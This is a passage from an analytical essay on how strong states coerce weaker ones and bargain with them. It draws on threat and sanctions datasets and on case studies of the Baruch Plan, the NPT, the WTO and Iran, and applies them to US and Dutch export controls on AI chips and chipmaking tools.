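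Her statistical evidence is thin. She finds that American threats worked in six of 11 cases (55%) during the Cold War, when force was more costly, and in two of eight (25%) afterwards. Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, disputes three of the earlier successes. One is Syria's withdrawal of its tanks from Jordan in 1970, after the United States sent ships to the Mediterranean. Sechser attributes the withdrawal to mechanical breakdowns and fierce Jordanian resistance, whereas Haun treats it as successful coercion. Recoding the three cases as failures cuts the Cold War rate to 27%, almost the same as the later rate.

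Sechser also asks why anyone would doubt a threat that is easy to carry out. He thinks American threats are hard to believe because the force needed to defeat a stubborn opponent is still very expensive. Muammar Gaddafi could hold out in 2011 partly because President Obama had publicly ruled out sending ground troops to Libya.

This seems right, and it matters for AI. If A can stop B's project by refusing to sell B chips, B has little reason to doubt a threat to do so. If a chip cut-off would only delay the project and A would have to bomb data centres to end it, B may conclude that A will stop at the cut-off. Estimates of how little A would lose by coercing B are therefore useful only if they refer to a method that would stop the project.

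It is still unclear whether costly signals make threats more likely to succeed. In Sechser's 210 cases, threats succeeded far more often when the challenger also mobilised troops or made a show of force. But states may mobilise mainly when they care most about winning. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a Stanford thesis, draws on more than 124,000 archival documents to catalogue American presidents' threats and military mobilisations since 1970. Its results cast doubt on the usual theories of costly signals, and on theories about reputation and assurances.

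### Sanctions

Sanctions resemble chip restrictions more closely than invasions do. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes the TIES dataset, the main source on threats of sanctions. The researchers searched news archives for cases in which a state restricted, or threatened to restrict, trade, aid or finance to change another state's policy. They found 1,412 cases. States imposed sanctions in 845 of them and only threatened them in the other 567.

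TIES records separately whether the target gave in completely, gave in partly or negotiated a settlement, and whether this happened before or after sanctions began. It has no single measure of success, so a researcher who counts every settlement as a success will get a much higher rate than one who counts only complete surrender.

The Global Sanctions Database covers only sanctions that states imposed. According to The New York Times (2022), these sanctions completely achieved 35% of their goals, although two of the economists involved caution that such judgements are partly subjective. The newspaper also reports that the overall success rate appears higher in TIES when researchers also count threats.

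Threats can succeed more often than imposed sanctions because the most vulnerable targets give in first. Suppose A threatens 100 countries with a chip cut-off:

1. Forty of them depend heavily on A's chips and give in at once.
2. A cuts off the other 60, and 15 of these eventually give in.
3. Only 25% of the imposed cut-offs work.
4. A still gets its way with 55 of the 100 countries.

A study of imposed sanctions alone would miss the first 40 countries and make A look much weaker than it is. However, not all of the 567 threats in TIES that never led to sanctions succeeded. The dataset treats a case as over if nobody mentions the threat for a year, so some of these were threats a government dropped.

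Even an unsuccessful sanction can be useful to the country that imposes it. Morgan told The New York Times that carrying out sanctions can make later threats more believable. A state leading in AI could therefore cut off chip supplies to a country that refuses to sign an agreement, at a loss to itself, to persuade other countries to sign.

The TIES sanctions dataset is a limited guide to very unequal disputes over AI. Nearly half of its cases are about trade alone, and the most frequent targets include the United States, Japan and South Korea, which are not weak economies. It also ends in 2005, long before the current restrictions on AI chips.

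### Strikes on nuclear programmes

The closest military precedent for destroying a rival's data centres may be an attack on a nuclear programme. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, 2010) examines when states do this, using cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country that did not yet have nuclear weapons. For example, Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States considered striking China's programme in the early 1960s but decided against it.

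Attacks, and serious consideration of them, were more likely if the two countries had fought before, if their foreign policies diverged, or if the country developing the technology was highly autocratic. Fuhrmann and Kreps also concluded that states will accept substantial costs to attack a programme that frightens them enough. This fits Fearon's point that costs matter relative to the stakes. On this evidence, a friendly democracy with a large AI project would be at less risk of an American strike than a hostile autocracy, even if its project were just as easy to destroy.

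Fuhrmann and Kreps explain when states attack, so their results don't provide a success rate for the bargaining calculation. Their data also end long before the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. But they include attacks that governments considered and rejected, which a list of actual strikes would omit.

### Concessions that leave no record

The datasets on threats all leave out cases in which a state gives in before anyone threatens it. The cases researchers can observe therefore differ systematically from the ones they can't, which is called a selection effect. This effect could produce the surprising pattern in Sechser's table even if strong states were far better than weak ones at getting their way.

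Suppose a strong state and a weaker one each have 100 disputes with other countries. The numbers below are invented.

| | Strong state | Weaker state |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that give in without a threat | 70 | 10 |
| Threats it makes | 30 | 10 |
| Threats that succeed | 11 | 6 |
| Success rate a researcher would see | 37% | 60% |
| Disputes in which it gets its way | 81 | 16 |

The strong state threatens only countries that have already refused to yield, which are the hardest to coerce, while the weaker state drops any dispute in which a threat would not have a good chance of success. A researcher who looked only at the threats would therefore conclude that strength was a disadvantage.

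Some threats in the data were never meant to succeed. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Haun writes, the White House feared that Saddam would accept its demands and keep his army intact. A great power may also make demands to gain time while it moves troops, or to justify a war it has already chosen. These cases lower the success rate of threats, but we can learn little from them about whether a weak state could have resisted a threat that was meant to work.

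The missing cases can also make strong states look more successful than they are. Haun notes that his data omit disputes in which a great power gave way to a weak state before any crisis began. Governments have good reason to hide such retreats, so nobody knows how many there were. But strong states probably needed to give way less often than weak ones did. If so, the visible cases understate the power of strong states overall.

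### What a lower success rate gains for the weaker state

Suppose A's chance of success is 71%, as in Haun's broadest measure, instead of 90%. A would still lose 5 points by using coercion and B would lose 8:

1. Coercion is now worth 71 − 5 = 66 points to A, so B can get up to 34, compared with 15 before.
2. Coercion is worth 29 − 8 = 21 points to B, so B will no longer accept less than that.
3. The bargaining range is still 13 points wide, but all of it has moved 19 points in B's favour.

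The same arithmetic gives B's maximum for other success rates.

| A's chance of success | Where the rate comes from | B's maximum if A loses 5 points | B's maximum if A loses 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | The original example | 15 | 11 |
| 71% | Haun, any means including war | 34 | 30 |
| 56% | Haun, without a major war or invasion | 49 | 45 |
| 35% | Imposed sanctions that fully achieved their goals | 70 | 66 |

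Even if A has a 71% chance of success and loses only 1 point, B can get twice as much as in the original example. So a leading state that loses almost nothing by making threats could still have to offer generous terms if those threats often fail.

The last row probably overstates B's bargaining strength, because a state can still use force if its sanctions fail. Force is harder to use if B has nuclear weapons or a powerful ally, and in that case the rates that exclude major wars are more relevant. The 71% in the second row includes several wars. A would normally lose far more than 5 points in a war, which would push B's maximum above 34.

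All of these rates come from visible disputes. If the countries that gave in quietly were the ones A could most easily have coerced, a typical weak state faces worse odds than the countries in Haun's data did. Its maximum would then be closer to the 15 points in the first row.

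## Four historical cases: the Baruch Plan, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the WTO and Iran

Averages over hundreds of disputes don't show how governments chose between a deal and coercion. Historians know much more about that choice in a few famous negotiations, including three over nuclear technology and one over trade. In all four, the United States was the strongest party or shared that position with one other power. Famous cases tend to be unusual, so these are better evidence of how a mechanism works than of how often it operates.

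### The Baruch Plan: a monopoly that Washington did not fight to keep

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, who represented it at the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. Once the authority's controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Any country that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment.

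The Soviet Union replied within days with its own plan, which would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones first, leaving controls for later. Baruch's plan required the Soviets to open their territory to inspectors while the United States still had bombs, whereas the Soviet plan required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk, a nearly pure case of a commitment problem. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan also needed the Security Council's approval, which Moscow could veto, and the talks went on for years without result.

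The Soviet Union's outside option, building its own bomb, was better than anything in the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and spies inside the American project were saving his scientists a lot of time. If he refused the deal, his country would be vulnerable for some years but would then have a bomb. American intelligence analysts thought this would most likely take until 1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949.

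The United States could let its atomic monopoly run out or use force while it lasted. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the American bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any non-ally's capacity to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviets with war unless they accepted international control, and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking them. Such calls continued after the first Soviet test. In August 1950 the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly proposed a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The government disowned his speech, and President Truman said on the radio that the country did not believe in preventive war.

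The military case for holding back was strong. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later, and it did not know where the Soviets were building theirs. It had sent most of its soldiers home, while the Soviet army was in central Europe. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%. The committee concluded that the attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning Western Europe.

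There was also a moral objection, since a surprise attack on a recent ally would have reminded many Americans of Pearl Harbor. It is hard to tell how much this mattered in 1946, when an attack would probably have failed anyway. By 1950 the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviets had a handful. Yet NSC 68, a secret review of American strategy, still rejected striking first, both because the attack would not force a surrender and because many Americans would find it repugnant.

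The Soviet Union neither gained nor gave up anything under the Baruch Plan, and the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. The case is a poor test of what a state does when coercion is easy, because even with the only bombs, coercing the Soviet Union would have required great sacrifices and probably failed. A country with the only superintelligence could be in a similar position at first, if its rival had hidden its data centres well or could seize Taiwan in response.

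### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: two enemies restrain everyone else

By the mid-1960s five countries had nuclear weapons and many others could have built them. Despite their rivalry, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on a treaty to stop more countries from getting them. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. As Hunt (2022) explains in *The Nuclear Club*, it set New Year's Day 1967 as the cutoff for recognition as a nuclear power. The five existing nuclear powers could keep their weapons, and all other members had to promise never to acquire any.

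The non-nuclear states won two promises in return. Article IV recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology and commits members to share it. Article VI commits every member, including the nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but sets no deadline or penalty.

The non-nuclear states also won a time limit. Both superpowers wanted the treaty to last forever, but a group of states that included Switzerland and Italy refused to bind themselves permanently without firm guarantees of disarmament. According to *A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025), the superpowers had to settle for 25 years. The members would then decide whether to extend the treaty, which gave the non-nuclear states something to bargain with.

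Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that neither consent nor coercion alone could have made the Non-Proliferation Treaty work. In their account, most states complied willingly, a few wanted the bomb regardless, and the superpowers colluded to coerce those few despite being enemies. Scholars had previously explained the treaty either as a grand bargain that most countries accepted because they preferred it to a world full of nuclear-armed neighbours, or as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else.

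Some invented numbers show why both parts matter. Suppose 20 states are considering nuclear weapons, preventing their spread is worth 40 points to each superpower, and coercing one state costs 10:

1. If all 20 states resist, coercing them costs 200 points. Each superpower would pay 100 even if they shared the cost, so they don't try.
2. If 15 states comply willingly, coercing the other five costs 50. A superpower acting alone would still lose more than it gained.
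3. If the two share that cost, each pays 25 to gain 40, so they enforce the treaty.

Sharing the work also reduced the risk that a superpower would drive its allies into its rival's camp by pressuring them while the rival did nothing. Both superpowers bribed and threatened some of their clients into signing. Their joint pressure also made willing compliance more attractive. Reviewing the argument in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), the historian Hal Brands notes that a country is readier to give up the bomb if it expects the great powers to keep its rivals from getting one.

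Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers came to want this because new nuclear states had disrupted their alliances. France had become a more difficult partner for Washington, and China for Moscow. Leopoldo Nuti, another historian in Maddux's forum, is unconvinced and gives more weight to Soviet fears about West Germany and to the fact that by the 1960s each superpower could devastate the other. In the case of AI, if Coe and Vaynman are right, the United States and China might cooperate to restrain other countries once their own partners became troublesome enough. If Nuti is right, they would first have to feel vulnerable to each other, so a growing American lead would make collusion less likely.

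The collusion also had limits. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan's help and largely stopped objecting to its nuclear programme. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, said Washington would "set that aside for the time being". Still, Coe and Vaynman find support for their theory in data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or comply with it. They conclude that the treaty substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

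By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty's initial 25-year term ended, the Soviet Union no longer existed. At the extension conference in 1995, Indonesia wanted to renew the treaty for 25 years at a time, Venezuela wanted five more years, and Mexico and Egypt also opposed making it permanent. The United States nevertheless got a permanent extension, without conditions and by consensus.

Craig and colleagues describe how the United States did this. American officials had the conference moved from Geneva to New York, where more small states had diplomats. Only 84 of the 140 members had attended the previous conference, but 174 states took part in this one. The US Department of Energy paid for a delegate to fly in from the Pacific island state of Palau. They also approached critics one at a time instead of bargaining with them as a bloc. President Clinton sent tough messages to Mexico and Egypt,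 and his Secretary of State pointed out that American aid had just saved Mexico's economy from collapse. Venezuela's ambassador resigned in protest when his government gave in.

The American legal position may have been even more effective. Washington maintained that the treaty would remain in force if the conference failed to agree. On that view, a country that blocked the extension would have angered the United States and still had the same obligations. That removed most of the leverage the time limit had given the non-nuclear states.

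| What non-nuclear states wanted | What they got | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A say over how long the treaty lasted | A 25-year limit in 1968 | They gave it up in 1995 |
| Nuclear disarmament | Article VI in 1968, and a non-binding declaration in 1995 | Large cuts after the Cold War, but no binding timetable |
| A ban on nuclear tests | A call for a treaty | States signed one in 1996, but it has never taken effect |
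| A ban on making material for bombs | A call for negotiations | Negotiations have not begun |
| A Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | A resolution | No such zone exists |

Craig and colleagues call this a near-total American victory. They think it was possible because critics no longer had a rival superpower to turn to. Brazil joined the treaty in 1998 after calling it unjust for decades, and a senior Brazilian official explained that decision in much the same way.

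Christopher Westdal, who was there as Canada's ambassador, rejected the idea that the nuclear powers had forced the result. South Africa, which had recently dismantled its own bombs, had its own reasons to want a permanent treaty. The world's nuclear stockpile has also shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,000, though mainly through deals between Washington and Moscow. These points contradict Craig and colleagues less than they might seem to. Most governments did want the treaty to survive, but many opposed making it permanent without a binding promise in return, and they lost on that issue.

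Well over 100 states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty within a dozen years, and another 51 joined in the 1990s, including France and China. The United States had pressed China to join by imposing sanctions and making nuclear cooperation conditional on membership. More than 30 states have explored building nuclear weapons, but only nine have them today.

The main hold-outs from the Non-Proliferation Treaty are India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons. India did quite well by staying out. In 2008 the United States persuaded other suppliers to sell it civilian nuclear technology even though it had not joined. North Korea is the only member to have withdrawn. It left in 2003, tested a bomb three years later, and has faced severe sanctions and isolation as a result.

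Researchers disagree about what has kept the Non-Proliferation Treaty in place for more than half a century. The Carnegie Endowment has set out the view that nearly 200 states will stay motivated only if the nuclear powers respect their desire for equity and eliminate nuclear weapons. The three decades since 1995 suggest that members can resent unequal terms for a long time without leaving. But American pressure may be weakening. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, argue that US efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons are becoming less effective, and the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that competition among great powers is eroding the cooperation behind the treaty. If so, members may be less willing to tolerate unequal terms in the future than they have been so far.

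### The WTO: joining voluntarily and ending up worse off

The World Trade Organization was created without any threat of force. Before 1995, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which dated from 1947, set the main rules of world trade. Its members generally had to offer each other the same low tariffs. A developing country could therefore benefit when the United States or the European Community cut tariffs, even if it had refused to sign newer agreements on other subjects.

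In the Uruguay Round of negotiations, from 1986 to 1994, the two big trading powers wanted rules on services and intellectual property. Many developing countries, led by India and Brazil, resisted. GATT worked by consensus, so in principle any member could block the result.

The United States and the European Community found a way around this:

1. They combined the new rules into a single package, which a country had to accept or reject almost whole. Pauwelyn (2005), in *The Transformation of World Trade*, counts more than 30 agreements, all but two of them binding on every member.
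2. The package included a new legal agreement called GATT 1994, which largely repeated the old text.
3. The two powers joined the new organisation and left the old GATT, which ended their duty to offer low tariffs to countries that stayed behind.

A country that refused could remain in the old agreement, but the world's two largest markets would no longer be in it. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg, 2002) argues that consensus at GATT and the WTO hides this kind of pressure. It finds that when members bargain within the rules, the results are roughly balanced and leave everyone better off, but when powerful states use leverage from outside the rules, the results are lopsided and may leave some members worse off. Trade rounds have opened with bargaining within the rules and closed with powerful states using outside leverage, and only the final stage produces binding law.

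Gruber's idea of go-it-alone power explains why countries sign such deals without anyone forcing them to. Suppose a developing country gets 10 points from the old agreement while the large markets are members, but would get only 4 after they leave. Joining the new organisation would give it 7. Once the large markets have left, the country can choose only between 7 and 4, so it applies to join. It is better off than if it had refused, but worse off than before the negotiations began.

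Go-it-alone power differs from an ordinary threat in that the leading countries need not want to punish anyone. If they get 50 points from the old arrangement and would get 60 from going ahead alone, they will leave the arrangement whatever the others do. If they would get only 45 alone, a threat to leave would be a bluff, and the weaker countries could hold out. Gruber also applied the idea to Mexico, which sought a trade deal with the United States after the Americans had made one with Canada.

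The weaker countries did get something from the WTO. Rich countries agreed to remove their quotas on textiles and clothing over ten years, and poorer ones got extra time to apply the rules on intellectual property. Under GATT, a country accused of breaking the rules could block the case against it. The WTO ended this, which helped small states because they could now win a case against the United States. So not every developing country necessarily lost, but Steinberg argues that the process gave them no assurance of gaining.

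The WTO has lasted for more than 30 years and has over 160 members, but its enforcement has been less successful. The United States objected to some of the rulings against it and blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and the appeals body stopped working in December 2019. A losing country can now leave a case unresolved by appealing to a body that does not function.

A state leading in AI could similarly offer its best models and chips only to countries that joined its agreement. This would work best with countries that mainly want access. It would do less to stop a dangerous project in a country that stayed out.

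### Iran: a deal, then force, then neither side willing to settle

In 2015 Iran reached a nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Without a deal, Iran could keep enriching uranium under sanctions, and the United States could tighten the sanctions or bomb the enrichment sites. Brewer (2026), in *Negotiating an Age of Conquest*, reports that the Obama administration told Iran about a new bomb for destroying underground targets, to show that the United States had an alternative to negotiating.

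Iran agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, compared with the roughly 90% needed for a weapon, and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. It also accepted extensive inspections. In return, it got relief from sanctions and kept an enrichment industry. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb under the deal, up from two or three months. Critics objected that Iran could keep its enrichment industry and that the limits would expire. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) repeatedly found that Iran was complying.

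President Trump left the deal in May 2018, expecting that sanctions would produce a better one. Iran stayed within the limits for another year and then began to exceed them. By the time Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had about 972 pounds (441 kg) of uranium enriched to 60%. The head of the IAEA said this could be enough for up to ten bombs.

The bombing damaged the sites but also ended inspections there. By late February 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026), inspectors had still not returned. They could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. Satellite images showed regular traffic at a tunnel complex where Iran had stored some of it.

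A new deal seemed possible at that point. Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, said that Iran had agreed to turn its stockpile irreversibly into fuel and admit inspectors. Report's *Iran agrees to relinquish stockpiles of enriched uranium* (2026) also notes that the two sides were still far apart. The United States reportedly wanted Iran to dismantle its three main sites and ship all its enriched uranium abroad, while an Iranian official had said it would export nothing. Brewer writes that the Trump administration avoided compromise because it thought more pressure would bring better terms. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked.

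A ceasefire followed in April, but Iran was restricting ships in the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. The United States began blockading Iranian ports to end the restrictions. In mid-June the two sides signed a memorandum. Iran got a 60-day waiver to sell oil in dollars, according to My Big Plunge's *Iran Rejects US Claims on Nuclear Inspections*. Vice President Vance announced that inspectors would return, but *Iran to continue IAEA cooperation under existing framework, SNSC decision* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, carried a denial that Iran had made any new commitment. The memorandum soon collapsed in a dispute over the strait, and the blockade resumed on 14 July.

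By early December neither side was giving way. Trump said on 1 December that the United States no longer needed a deal. Three days later Iran's security chief said the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until Washington met all seven of Iran's conditions, including an end to the blockade and the release of frozen Iranian money (Sputnik, *Iran Will Not Make Concessions to US on Opening Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). Iran also still refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

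| | Under the 2015 deal, before the US left | After the strikes, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment sites | Working, within limits | Damaged, with their condition unclear |
| Enriched uranium | No more than 300 kg, at 3.67% | Last estimate 441 kg at 60%, location unconfirmed |
| Inspections | Regular access | In the latest quarter, only at the undamaged Bushehr power plant |
| Pressure on Iran | Relief from nuclear sanctions | Sanctions and a naval blockade |
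| Strait of Hormuz | Open | Shipping about 65% below its pre-war level in mid-November |

The details on inspections in 2026 come from EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026), and the shipping figure comes from the Bulgarian newspaper Standart's *Иран каза кога ще отвори Ормузкия проток*. Iran built up its stockpile between 2019 and 2025, so the stockpile grew because the deal collapsed rather than because of the bombing.

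The attacks damaged enrichment sites that the deal had let Iran keep. They probably delayed any attempt to build a bomb, but without inspections nobody outside Iran can say by how long. Under the deal, the United States would have had a long warning if Iran began making bomb material. In late 2026 the programme was damaged but the United States could not monitor it. Whether that is better or worse than the situation under the deal depends on what has survived.

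The war has hurt both sides. Iran's prices were 89% higher in October than a year earlier, and food prices had more than doubled, according to the Vietnamese site Soha's *Iran cảnh báo ngừng xuất khẩu dầu* (2026). An Iranian drone strike in Kuwait killed six American soldiers. The war has also disrupted energy markets worldwide. The blockade had not reopened the Strait of Hormuz by early December, though CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reports that it had turned back 163 ships and that Trump was calling it the best in naval history.

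Brewer takes Iran as evidence that military superiority does not lead directly to political results. In her view, a state's ability to hold out often matters more in negotiations than its material strength. Bombs and sanctions destroy a country's means of resisting, which it can often replace, and they may strengthen its motive to resist. She also argues that if a state abandons its agreements or attacks during talks, others will ask for more next time or refuse to negotiate.

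Her argument fits events since July, when she published it, but it does not settle whether the war was a mistake. She does not estimate the harm done by the war or compare it with the likely harm from a larger Iranian programme. Some of the 2015 limits would have begun to expire by now even if everyone had kept to them, and Iran may yet give in to the blockade. The case does show that a stronger state can badly misjudge its own losses. The attacks of June 2025 had done the United States little harm, which may have made a second round look easy. But the Strait of Hormuz gave Iran the same kind of leverage that the mineral gave B, and this time Iran used it.

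### Comparing the four

| Case | Stronger side's alternative to a deal | Weaker side's alternative | What the weaker side obtained | How long the result held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Let the monopoly run out, or attack with few bombs | Build its own bomb | No deal, and a bomb in 1949 | The monopoly ended after four years |
| NPT, 1968 | Coerce many potential nuclear states | Stay out and keep the option of a bomb | Civilian technology, a promise to negotiate on disarmament and a 25-year limit | In force since 1970, with one withdrawal |
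| NPT extension, 1995 | Treat the treaty as still in force | Block the extension and anger the only superpower | Non-binding promises | Still in force |
| WTO, 1994–95 | Leave the old agreement | Stay in it without the largest markets | An end to textile quotas, and a stronger court | Since 1995, without working appeals since 2019 |
| Iran, 2015 | Tighter sanctions or bombing | Enrich uranium under sanctions | Sanctions relief and limited enrichment | Less than three years until the US left |

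The United States went to war only with Iran, although its technical lead over the Soviet Union in 1946 was just as striking. Neither country had a bomb, but the Soviets could have taken Western Europe, and American planners knew it. Iran could close a strait, but that did not deter the United States. Leverage seems to prevent an attack only if the stronger side takes it seriously beforehand. A middle power that relied on an untested chokepoint to protect its AI programme would therefore be taking a considerable risk.

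The stronger side gave up the least for its gains in the 1995 extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and at the WTO. In both cases, powerful states changed what would happen to countries that refused, instead of rewarding them for agreeing or attacking them. The simple version of the bargaining model leaves this out because it treats each side's outside option, meaning what it would get without an agreement, as fixed. A government that can change the other side's outside option may never need to find out how much it would lose by using force.

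These cases also give little support to the idea that unfair agreements break down sooner. Many members thought the NPT and the WTO were unfair, yet both have lasted for decades. The Iran deal gave the weaker side more of what it wanted but fell apart within three years. The United States left that deal and disabled the WTO's appeals body, apparently expecting to lose little in either case. Most weaker members stayed in the NPT and the WTO because leaving would have hurt them badly. North Korea left the NPT, but it was about to acquire a weapon that would make it much harder to punish.

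## How states have used pressure over AI since 2022

Since 2022, governments have begun to use the chokepoints in the AI supply chain against each other. The United States has withheld chips, chipmaking machines and, for 19 days, two AI models. China has withheld minerals that American factories need. The governments were arguing over exports and tariffs, not negotiating a limit on frontier AI. A state that feared a rival's superintelligence might put up with losses that would make it back down in a trade dispute, so we can't infer from these cases what states would accept in an AI treaty. They are better evidence of how much harm each side could do and whether concessions made under pressure lasted.

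### Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines

The United States wants to keep China from making advanced AI chips, but it shares control of the necessary machines with two allies. The Dutch company ASML makes the best lithography machines, and Japan's Tokyo Electron and Nikon make other tools that chip factories need. If American companies alone stopped selling to China, Chinese factories could buy from these companies instead.

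Washington had already won one concession from the Dutch. The Netherlands has barred ASML from selling its extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the partisan pro-Trump newsletter Amuse on X, gives this account of how it happened. One machine bound for China contained too few American parts for Washington to block the sale itself, so Secretary of State Mike Pompeo took the matter to the Dutch prime minister. The Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment, the export licence lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine.

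In October 2022 the United States restricted exports by American makers of chipmaking equipment and lobbied other countries to do the same. Asia Financial's *Dutch Restrict Chip Exports Amid US Push to Tighten China Curbs* recounts that Japan and the Netherlands soon agreed in principle to join. Japan began restricting 23 types of equipment in July 2023. In September the Netherlands began requiring licences for ASML's best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that can still make AI chips, though slowly and with a lot of waste. ASML said it would not need to change its financial guidance, so the concession appeared to cost little.

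The demands continued after that. Asia Financial reported that, before either ally's rules had taken effect, the United States was planning to stop foreign machines with even a small percentage of American parts from reaching about six Chinese factories.

The United States can also use its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to products made abroad with certain American technology or software. Under this rule, ASML may need permission from Washington to ship a Dutch machine to China. The rule is hard to ignore because Dutch and Japanese toolmakers depend on American parts. Washington used it against Huawei in 2020 and later extended it to chipmaking equipment.

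The Dutch government responded by writing similar rules of its own, keeping the legal right to decide but mostly deciding as Washington wished. In September 2024 it took over the licensing of two older DUV models that Washington had begun to control. From April 2025 it also required licences for some measuring and inspection equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment* reports that this change closely followed American policy.

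These restrictions have lasted, but they left much trade in place. Chinese companies accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024, as they bought the machines they could still get. The Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron are also still allowed to service advanced machines in China, while American toolmakers are not.

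### A bill that would compel allies to align

In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced the MATCH Act to close these gaps. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, describes how the Senate version would work:

1. The administration would have 150 days to persuade allies to adopt comparable controls, with a possible extension of up to 90 days.
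2. If diplomacy failed and further delay would materially harm American security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict the allies' machines itself.
3. The restrictions would cover repairs and software updates as well as new sales.

The servicing provision could matter most. Chinese memory-chip makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), but without ASML's maintenance their factories would produce fewer usable chips within 12 to 18 months. ASML's chief financial officer warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14–15%. That would be almost €5 billion, based on its 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion.

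The Dutch government called the bill's reach over foreign companies "unacceptable". IBC World News' *Netherlands opposes US chip export control bill* reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that no other country would dictate Dutch policy. On 25 November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that his government was focused on stopping the bill from passing. He and his Chinese counterpart also issued a joint statement stressing continued dialogue on export controls, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. The Dutch government, under pressure from its ally in Washington, was at least publicly signalling that it had other partners.

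The lobbying has had limited success so far. In early December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the bill would now let ASML service restricted machines with American permission, whereas an earlier draft would have banned the work outright. American toolmakers also had reasons to want changes, so Dutch lobbying may not have been the cause. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December.

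The bill would put pressure on the Netherlands by changing what happens if it refuses to adopt the American rules. Suppose ASML would lose €5 billion in sales under those rules. Today the Dutch government can refuse, and ASML keeps most of that money. Under the bill, Washington would impose the rules on a country that refused, so ASML would lose the €5 billion either way. The Netherlands might then prefer to adopt the rules itself and keep control of the licences. Washington took a similar approach to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995, when it maintained that a country blocking the treaty's extension would still have the same obligations.

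The Dutch could still have a reason to hold out. China protested against their 2023 restrictions, and it would probably be slower to punish Dutch companies if Washington had forced the rules on the Netherlands.

Amuse on X objects to the bill for a different reason. It argues that Trump can already deny licences, lean on allies and offer them concessions, and that Congress would weaken him by deciding in advance what an ally must give up. Schelling's argument about commitment implies the opposite, since a negotiator who cannot accept less may get more. I expect the commitment would help if the United States wants matching export rules most from the Dutch, and would hurt if the Dutch could offer something better.

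The Netherlands has not used its own chokepoint, ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. Refusing to sell or service them outside China would do the United States enormous harm. It would also ruin ASML, which expects about 80% of this year's sales to come from customers outside China, and it would anger the country that leads NATO. These consequences for the Dutch make the threat hard to believe. The chokepoint probably makes Washington more patient with them, but it has not let them set the terms.

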